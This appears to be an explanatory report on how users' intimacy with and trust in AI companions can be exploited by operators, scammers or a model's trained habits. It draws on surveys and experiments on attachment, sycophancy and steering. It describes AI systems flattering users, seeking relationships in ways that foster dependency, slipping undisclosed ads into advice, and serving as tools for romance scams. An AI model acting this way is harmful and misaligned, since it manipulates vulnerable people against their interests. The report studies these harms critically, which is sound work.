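# How intimacy and trust in AI companions can be exploited

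## AI companions, trust, and what it means to call trust an attack surface

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are built for this purpose, such as Replika, where a user shapes one lasting friend or partner, and Character.AI, where people talk with many invented personalities. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for products like these, designed for sustained social and emotional interaction. But people also form such ties with general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which weren't sold to them as friends. A definition based on use covers both kinds of product, and it fits the risk better because what a user could lose depends more on what she confides and believes than on how the product is described.

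The closeness that makes a companion comforting may also leave its user open to exploitation. Someone who feels that a chatbot cares about her may tell it secrets, follow its advice on money or health, and pay to keep it. The company that runs the chatbot or a criminal could profit from this trust. The chatbot's trained habits could also harm her without anyone intending it.

### How many people use them

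Estimates of the share of US adults who use AI for companionship range from 4% to 27%, mostly because surveys word the question differently. In a February survey, 4% of adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The high estimate comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), in which Rainie and Husser screened about 4,000 internet-using adults in May and classed 27% of them as companion users.

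That 27% includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Two thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment, but only 32% had discussed their feelings with it, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. This means that about 9% of internet-using adults discuss their feelings with a chatbot and about 5% turn to one when lonely. These figures are close to Pew's, although the two surveys differ in base and time window. Roughly one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company, and perhaps one in ten for emotional support.

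Most companion use happens on general chatbots. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. A safeguard that covered only products sold as companions would therefore miss most adult use. Romantic use may be more common among young people. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 10% to 15% of young adults with a human partner also regularly interact with an AI romantic companion.

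Figures for teenagers are higher and just as sensitive to wording. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once, and over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romantic role-play. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, backs a ban on these products for minors. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about AI in general and found that 86% used it, and that more than a third of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues cite a US survey in which 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

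The best recent numbers from outside the United States come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, the most common rating of relationships with AI companions was medium. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

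### Trust, and how it differs from reliance

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will, or lack of good will. To trust someone is to put something one values within that person's reach, leave them some discretion over it, and expect them not to abuse that discretion. People can rely on someone without counting on that person's good will. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied only on his routine.

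A pocket calculator, like Kant's habits, can fail the person who relies on it but cannot betray her. It is harder to say whether a companion can betray its user, because whether a chatbot has any good will is at best an open question. Baier's definition of trust doesn't require an answer, because it depends on what the trusting person expects. A user who believes that her companion cares about her has accepted the vulnerability whether or not it does. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the main report on the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent, responsive language gives a strong impression of a mind behind the words, and that knowing one is talking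 to a program may not be enough to dispel it.

People also make themselves vulnerable without much trust. One way is self-disclosure, the psychologists' term for telling another party personal facts, feelings or secrets. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private. So at least 8% of users had confided in a chatbot without much trust that their conversations were private.

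In a 1995 study of managers, the organisational researcher Daniel McAllister distinguished affective trust, which rests on feeling cared for and understood, from cognitive trust, which rests on judging the other person competent and reliable. A man may confide in his sister but not trust her to do his taxes. Teenagers seem to make the same distinction, since half of those in the 2025 Common Sense survey distrusted AI companions' advice. The distinction matters more than usual with chatbots because, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a system can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of any demonstrated competence. A chatbot's warm tone is therefore very weak evidence that its advice is well considered, whereas a friend's concern is at least some evidence that she has thought about the problem.

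Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, and a single score can hide the difference. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that represented a wildlife charity, used a questionnaire with twelve items. The items cover whether using the chatbot is risky, whether it will act in the user's best interest (roughly Baier's good will), whether it is competent, and whether the user could depend on it. Researchers often report an effect on such a score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. An effect of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scored half a standard deviation above the other group's average, which is higher than about 69% of that group if the scores follow a bell curve. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect can matter a good deal in a product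 with millions of users.

### A figure that answers back

People had strong feelings for someone who was not really there long before chatbots. "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction", a 1956 paper by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, describes the bonds that audiences formed with radio and television performers. Performers spoke conversationally, as if to one person, and over months audience members came to feel that they knew the performer. Horton and Wohl called this a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure that feels mutual to the person who has it. One of their cases was the Lonesome Gal, a radio host who addressed her male listeners as though each were her sweetheart.

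The Lonesome Gal read the same script to every listener and could not hear their replies, so the broadcaster learned nothing from a man who told the radio his troubles. An AI companion replies to each user individually, often drawing on earlier conversations. The company therefore receives what the user discloses, and the companion's next message can take it into account. These conversations are also private. Normally only the user and the operator see them, whereas any journalist or regulator could tune in to the Lonesome Gal and judge what she was selling.

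The bond is still lopsided. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companions promise intimacy but are structured in a way that rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. The word "parasocial" still fits in that respect, but it conveys little about how much a companion can learn about its user or how closely it can tailor its replies to her.

### Trust as an attack surface

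In security engineering, a system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could make it work against its user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes these as points where an attacker can try to enter the system, cause an effect on it, or take data out. A website's login form and upload button are both such points, though both exist for good reasons. Engineers list these points and ask what each one gives access to and who might try to exploit it.

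The same analysis applies to trust. The assets are the user's money, secrets, beliefs, time and safety. The entry points are the things trust lets a companion do that a stranger could not: get answers to intimate questions, recommend something without arousing suspicion, or persuade the user to stay a little longer. These are Baier's discretion as an attacker would see it. There are three actors. The operator is the company that runs the product and sets its instructions, prices and data practices. An outside attacker is anyone else who uses a companion, its data or an imitation of one against the user. The third actor is the model itself, which may harm the user through tendencies it acquired in training. Calling it an actor means only that the harm starts in its output rather than in anyone's instructions, and does not imply a motive.

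The attack-surface analogy doesn't extend to the remedy. An engineer shrinks an attack surface by removing whatever the system can do without, but a companion that nobody trusted would be safe and nearly useless, and 59% of the companion users in the Elon survey agreed that AI gives them the support they need. A better aim, from *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, is appropriate reliance, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves and no more.

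### The fake friend dilemma

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) named the fake friend dilemma, in which a user thinks a chatbot is acting in her best interest when it serves other goals. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extended the idea from advertising in AI search to conversational AI generally, and sorted the harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. The situation described is a condition more than a dilemma, combining high trust in the chatbot with low alignment with the user's interests.

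A user's trust and an advertiser's influence each do less damage alone. A mattress banner under a chatbot's reply serves the advertiser, but the user can see that it is an ad. People discount a message when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and a recommendation inside a trusted reply gives them no cue to do so. To show how such a reply might read, Erickson posed as a user with symptoms of depression and got ChatGPT to work products into its advice: a Pepsi, then the antidepressant Lexapro, then vodka as a quick boost. He wrote prompts to elicit these replies and did not suggest that any product was already giving them. He was also writing about search, not companions. The argument should apply more strongly to companions if affection makes people more credulous, but that is an empirical question.

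Alignment can also be partial. A companion might console its user well for months and then try to sell her something on one bad evening, and the trust it had earned honestly would help make the sale. Baier proposed a moral test that suits such cases, which is whether the relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was counting on to keep it going. A user who learned that her companion became more affectionate whenever her subscription was due for renewal would probably leave.

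### One message, three actors

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she has lost her job and has not yet told her husband. The message reveals that her income has stopped, that she is upset, and that she is keeping a secret from him.

The operator already has the message on its servers and could use it to sell advertising, such as a loan offer placed between two consoling sentences. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a chatbot that wove undisclosed ads into its replies in much this way and was tested in an experiment with 179 people. The operator could also charge for the bond itself. If the free allowance of messages runs out just as she starts to talk, she has to decide whether to pay while she is distressed. Designers call a design a dark pattern when it steers users into acts they did not intend and that serve the operator. *Breaking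 Up is Hard to Do* (2026) identifies a relationship-based kind, which exploits the impulse to build and maintain relationships. A companion that pleads with her when she says goodnight would be another example.

An outside attacker needs either her chat log or a companion of his own. With a stolen log, he could write to her in her former employer's name about severance pay and ask for her bank details, or threaten to tell her husband. Without one, he could use a language model to pose as a friendly stranger online and wait for her to mention the job herself. A romance-baiting scam might begin this way. The fraudster builds affection over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment, perhaps presented in her case as a way to earn something until she finds work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which participants reported more emotional trust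 in AI chat partners than in human ones, and complied more often when the AI partner asked them to install an app.

The model could harm her without anyone directing it to. Suppose she adds that she may put her savings into a friend's café instead of looking for work, and the reply praises her courage. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views and choices whether or not they deserve it. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study in which people rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell the two apart. The model might also claim to have worried about her all day and tell her she can always come to it first. Researchers call this relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning claims of feeling, personal stories and signs of investment that invite a bond. Turning to the companion first for a night or two would probably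 do her no harm. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold for emotional overreliance at the point where relying on a companion becomes compulsive or exclusive, or erodes the user's own judgment. She would be nearing it if weeks went by and she had still told no one else.

She could not tell from the words alone whether the companion's line about always coming to it first came from an operator's instructions, a scammer's script or ordinary training. A court can fine the operator and the police can pursue the scammer, but if the line came from training, someone has to notice the habit and change the model.

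## How a bond with a companion forms

Researchers mostly describe the bond between a user and a companion as building in steps. The companion is available whenever the user wants it, its replies are warm and fit what she said, and it appears to remember her, though memory seems to matter less than one would expect. She tells it more, it responds with confidences of its own, and after a while she misses it when it is gone. The steps overlap in practice, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

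### Availability and response

A chatbot will answer at three in the morning, unlike a friend, who has to sleep and sometimes has troubles of her own. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, for minutes or hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others made it part of their lunch or bedtime routine.

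De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they seem to combine responsiveness, empathy, validation, constant availability and freedom from judgment. Availability alone can't explain the bond, since a diary is always available too. He compares companions with other things people grow attached to. A treasured object is there on demand but doesn't respond, and a celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know the fan exists. Human friends respond with empathy, but they aren't always free and they sometimes disapprove. The comparison is his own classification, not a measurement.

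A companion's responses matter largely because they make people feel heard. In experiments by De Freitas and others, talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred each day but did not accumulate. But De Freitas also cites a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A companion may therefore relieve loneliness about as well as a stranger in a single conversation, but less well than a stranger one gets to know.

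### Disclosure and memory

In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, the idea that relationships deepen as people tell each other more about themselves and the details become more intimate. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. In the best-known experiment, Arthur Aron and colleagues found in 1997 that people could come to feel close by answering a series of increasingly personal questions. Small talk did not have the same effect. Later work suggests that people also tell chatbots more personal things over repeated sessions.

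When two people confide in each other, both are safer because each knows something private about the other. An AI companion can make up its disclosures. If a user confides that she has felt like a failure and the companion replies that it has too, she has revealed a real secret in return for an invented one, and only she could be hurt if the conversation were shared.

Her disclosures also change what the chatbot says next. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users make equally personal disclosures after different conversation histories. The models' replies varied with the history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's perspective. Most of these differences were still detectable, though smaller, several turns after the conversation returned to shallow topics. Two users could type the same sentence and get different answers because one had confided more beforehand.

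Memory should let this process carry over from one day to the next. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent stored past conversations and opened each new one by mentioning something from the last. When students rated its memory highly, they felt more comfortable opening up in the next session, and that comfort led them to enjoy the session more. But the memory score averaged two questions, which asked whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student. Students who already felt familiar with the agent also gave it higher memory scores later. With 24 students, it's hard to tell whether the agent's memory made them feel closer to it or whether feeling closer made them rate its memory more highly.

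### Whether the bond is an attachment

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain infants' ties to their caregivers, and later psychologists extended it to adults. Its central idea is that people who are frightened or upset seek out a particular figure who makes them feel safe. Attachment relationships usually have four markers. The person tries to stay close to the figure (proximity maintenance), suffers when the figure is gone (separation distress), turns to the figure for comfort (safe haven), and draws enough confidence from the relationship to go out and do other things (secure base).

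De Freitas argues that companion users show all four. As evidence of closeness, he cites the daily routines of Replika users and a survey in which they rated their companion closer than anyone except a family member. As evidence of distress, he cites users' Reddit posts after Replika's operator removed erotic role-play from the app. These posts became sadder and expressed more loss than ChatGPT users' posts did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, with only a pet ranking higher. They were predicting their reaction to a loss that hadn't happened, but the Reddit posts suggest that the predictions had some basis.

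The relief from loneliness is evidence that a companion can act as a safe haven. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes further evidence from Xie and Pentina, who found that people who were distressed and short of human company became attached to a chatbot when they saw its replies as offering support, encouragement and security. De Freitas concedes that the secure base is the marker with the most tentative support. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who had none.

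Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, would not accept this evidence as proof of attachment. They write about robots, but their objection also applies to AI companions. Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, counted a bond as an attachment only if the person used the partner both for comfort and as a base for exploring, and would not accept another partner as a substitute. Reported closeness and long hours of use do not show that a bond meets these conditions. To show that a partner is not interchangeable, a researcher has to offer an alternative that the person could have preferred. By this standard, De Freitas has shown that people are fond of their companions and upset to lose them, but not that they are attached in Bowlby's sense.

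The distress matters more for exploitation than the dispute over the word. If losing the companion would hurt the user, whoever controls it has some power over her, and operators can change its personality or shut it down. De Freitas adds that users may feel responsible for a companion that seems to have needs. Leaving it then means abandoning someone who appears to be suffering, as well as giving up a source of comfort.

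### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the order in which a bond develops. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI about how they saw their companion, how much it felt like company, how much they engaged with it and told it, and how attached to and dependent on it they were. The answers fitted a model in which each step led to the next, in that order. When the researchers swapped the middle two steps, about half of the paths they had tested lost statistical significance. This gives the order some support, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot establish what came first.

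Users who credited a companion with more agency, meaning a capacity to think, plan and act, reported a stronger parasocial tie. Perceived agency predicted a strong bond better than how human the companion seemed. Users with a stronger tie engaged with the companion more, and those who engaged more were more attached and more dependent. Each of these links held when the researchers controlled for the other factors they had measured at the same stage. Self-disclosure predicted attachment less consistently, which fits poorly with social penetration theory. But the researchers' definition of engagement includes exchanging information about oneself, so disclosure and engagement are difficult to separate.

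Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these users talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a companion and listen, could see earlier chats. In the first week, people rated it much like their own companion on most measures. Its ratings dropped in the second week and rose again from the third, and the researchers projected that a few more sessions would close most of the remaining gap with people's own companions. Some of the recovery may be an artefact of dropout, because only 84 people finished and the less engaged were more likely to leave.

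The more important result is probably that, in the first week, people's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new one. They seem to have carried over a good part of the relationship. This counts against the idea that the partner is irreplaceable, and it means that a new chatbot need not build a relationship with an experienced user from scratch. But after four weeks, people still scored their own companion about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale of how unique and irreplaceable it was.

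### Turning the warmth up and down

People who attach easily may choose warm chatbots, so none of this shows that a warm chatbot causes attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) addressed this by assigning warmth at random.

Kirk and colleagues used a technique called steering. A language model represents text at each layer of its network as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding another list, a steering vector, to the activations shifts the model's output in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They added it at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, changing an activation h to h + λv, where v is the vector and λ sets the strength. At λ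 = 0 the model behaved as usual, at +1 it was strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

The study steered its models instead of instructing them to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through, models with written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved less than a quarter of a point. A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that readers saw more relationship-seeking as the steering strength, λ, rose and that the replies stayed coherent.

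In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier chats. A second trial gave another 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. The table shows the average difference, on 100-point scales, between the warm versions (λ above zero) and the cold ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial.

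| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Finding it likeable | +5.4 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
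| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |

Warmth made people like the model and feel close to it, but did not make it more useful to them. Its small effect on sharing is more worrying than it looks, because people were fairly willing to confide even in a cold model, which left less room for warmth to increase sharing. Comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. The topic made more difference, since discussing emotional matters raised comfort in sharing by 6.7 points and reliance by 8.6.

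As warmth increased, enjoyment and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the maximum, where the model's claims of feeling and lived experience may have struck people as false. People reading someone else's conversation seem even less tolerant of warmth. In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries rated simulated conversations. They found chatbots that validated users or claimed feelings and relationships less likeable and less trustworthy than plain ones. A reply that comforts the person it is meant for can seem cloying to anyone else, so outside reviewers may underestimate how well it works.

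People noticed whether the model had a memory. Those whose model had one scored it 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, against 33 for those whose model had none. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, but it did move them about three points towards seeing the AI as a friend. Among people whose model had no memory, those with warm versions rated them 13 points more personalised than those with cold versions did. This fits Sumida and colleagues' finding that feeling remembered was partly a product of the relationship, and it suggests that an operator could create much of that feeling without storing anything.

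### Liking it less and missing it more

Over the month, people enjoyed the warm models less but became more attached to them. In the first session they found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Roughly half of that change came from people tiring of the warm models and half from people coming to like the cold ones. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in every group, slightly faster with warm models, while the feeling of being understood declined. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on this and other work at the UK's AI Security Institute, described this as liking falling while wanting rises, and said that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. The claim that people sought more goes a little beyond the data, because the trial measured whether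 they intended to seek companionship, not whether they did.

One measure involved behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay, without pay for the extra time, to say goodbye. Forty-four percent stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in a trial with a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Politeness probably explains some of those goodbyes.

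Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Liking fell while distress rose for 23% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. When warm models and emotional topics were compared with cold models and policy debates, there was one more for every 11 people. "Dependency" is a strong word for a profile based only on the direction of two trends, one of them measured by a single question about sadness. Most companion use involves warm models and emotional topics, so the one-in-11 figure is more relevant.

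People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but they had no measurable benefit after a month. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold models (a difference of 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations), and social health was nearly the same (0.04 ± 0.06). These results rule out even what researchers usually call a small effect. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

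The trial has limits that matter for companions. Participants earned £12 an hour, so some of the sadness in the final week may have been about the study ending. But that would have affected every version alike, so it can't explain the 6-point gap between the warm and cold versions. Nearly all the other results came from people's reports of their own feelings. The conversations were also short, and only 8% of participants had been turning to AI for company or support every week. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night might be helped or harmed much more.

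*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But users chose for themselves whether to keep chatting, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to continue. The evidence is also limited because nearly two thirds of the original group did not take the second survey.

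### Why models became more relationship-seeking

Companies already sell models whose relationship-seeking is not far below the level that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of about 0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the strength of 0.5 at which attachment peaked. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) likewise found that the general-purpose models they tested encouraged companionship more than they kept boundaries. This tendency was strongest in Google's Gemma-3 and weakest in Microsoft's Phi-4.

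Companies could produce this unintentionally through the way they train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. They typically judge one short interaction. In the British trial, warmth looked best in the first conversation, so a developer who trains on first impressions will reward it more than long-term users would. Warmer models may also flatter users more. When Kirk and colleagues gave their steered model standard tests of sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a wider range of strengths than they used with participants.

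Collecting ratings over a longer period might not fully solve the problem. In an earlier essay, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk and four co-authors point out that standard training treats people's preferences as fixed and independent of the AI, but a relationship changes both what people want and how they judge what they get. A user who has grown fond of her companion no longer judges it neutrally. In the trial, people who felt more separation distress were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

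This explanation is plausible but unproven. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether training a model on short-term ratings makes it warmer, and companies may also have chosen friendlier personalities on purpose. Newer results suggest such choices matter a good deal. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models available in April 2026 by having another model play users who grew steadily more attached, including a recently widowed retiree. They scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). Anthropic's two Claude models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its smaller sibling about 0.4, Google's two Gemini models about 0.8, and xAI's two Grok models 0.8 and 1.0.

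The main judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured other Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order but found much smaller gaps, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Singh and colleagues attribute the differences to training choices rather than model size, because small and large models from the same company scored similarly. Training on human approval probably doesn't determine the scores by itself, since the companies all rely on it and their models still scored so differently.

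## Whether people believe a companion as they would a friend

A user who is attached to her companion may believe what it tells her, which is what a scammer or an advertiser would want. But a user can feel close to a companion, seek its advice, or believe what it says without doing the other two.

There is good evidence that devoted users feel close to their companions, and fairly good evidence that people will take personal problems to an agreeable chatbot. Surprisingly, people accept a great deal of what chatbots tell them even when they have only just started using one.

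### What a friend's name is worth

People will often do what a message asks because it appears to come from a friend. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected lists of friends from public social network pages and used them to email students at Indiana University, aged 18 to 24. Each email appeared to come from a friend and linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, at a web address that plainly did not belong to the university. Of the 487 students who got this email, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. Of another 94 students who got the same email from an invented stranger with a university address, 15 (16%) did so.

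The group that heard from a stranger was small, so the true share who would give up a password could be anywhere between about 9% and 23%, but the gap between the groups is large even at the top of that range. Among science students, none of the 17 who heard from a stranger gave up a password, while 77 of the 96 who got a message that appeared to come from a friend did. Seeing a friend's name was enough to make students overlook the wrong web address, though the friends themselves had no part in it. When the site falsely claimed to be overloaded and told them to try again later, some kept coming back to enter their passwords, in a few cases more than 80 times.

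The experiment measured compliance with a small request, which is a little different from belief. Most of the students probably never asked themselves whether the message was true. People trust a friend this way partly because, if he cheated them, he would lose the friendship and their mutual friends would hear about it. A companion has a history with its user but no reputation among her friends. It is unclear how much of a friend's credibility carries over to something that only feels like a friend.

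Social media influencers are a closer comparison, because their followers' bonds with them are parasocial. Han and Balabanis (2023), in *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact*, pooled 250 results from 53 articles, covering about 25,000 participants. An influencer's credibility, trustworthiness and perceived expertise all helped shape followers' attitudes, as did parasocial bonds. Source credibility theory explained the results best. It holds that a message persuades more when the audience finds its source credible, and Han and Balabanis count apparent good will as part of credibility, along with expertise and honesty. Credibility also influenced what followers did, and their sense of being similar to the influencer had a moderate effect.

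A bond with someone might make them more persuasive by making them seem more credible. Dolan (2022), in *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers' persuasive power, study suggests*, describes research by Delia Cristina Balaban and others that linked stronger bonds with an influencer to higher credibility and more persuasive power. This is a single study, and followers may also grow attached to people they already find credible. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers*, which pools 135 experiments, supports the link from credibility to persuasion. It also found that influencers were more effective than virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. An AI companion may start at a similar disadvantage, though unlike a virtual influencer it can tailor its replies.

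### Closer than a friend, for some

The best-known evidence of closeness comes from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 101 Replika users about eight relationships, including those with Replika, an app, a brand, a stranger, a close friend and a close family member. For each one, participants rated their satisfaction with it and how far they could count on it when things went wrong. They also showed how close it was by choosing one of seven drawings of two circles, where more overlap meant a closer relationship. Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member on all three measures. The researchers write in their summary that users felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked only about a "close friend".

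The researchers recruited these people through four Reddit forums for Replika users, whose members are probably unusually fond of the app. Of those surveyed, 72% had a monthly subscription and 37% thought of their Replika as a partner. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a possible sign that they were more reclusive than most people. If so, Replika may have rated above friends partly because their friendships were distant. The survey shows that a companion can matter more than a friend, but not how often this happens. In the Elon survey, which did not recruit from fan forums, 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend at all.

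Of the three questions, the one about counting on Replika comes closest to measuring trust, and it fits Baier's idea of relying on someone's good will. But none of the three was about whether users believed what Replika told them.

### Going to a chatbot for advice

People want more emotional support from friends than from chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the support they would want from someone close to them or from an AI system. Participants wanted much more understanding and care from a person (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and more validation (0.64), but about the same amount of practical information from either.

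The researchers then had 391 other people discuss a problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with them, or a neutral one, which set out several points of view without taking sides. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for care and validation, which people normally want from friends, but not for information.

In the three-week main study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. Participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among people with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. This effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it appeared early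 and lasted throughout, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as ready to ask it for personal advice as to ask the people closest to them.

Flattery could have had this effect by making people surer of themselves or by making them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect can be explained by something else participants reported. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the feelings overlap. Certainty did not explain the effect, since people with the sycophantic chatbot were no surer of their views than people with the neutral one. This fits the British trial, in which Kirk and colleagues'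 warm models made people feel understood without being more helpful. But Ibrahim and colleagues randomised only the flattery, so something else about an agreeable chatbot could have both made people feel understood and drawn them back.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives (a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough, and expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. These effects were small, but they matter for exploitation because a friend can't warn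 the user about the chatbot's bad advice if the user doesn't consult them.

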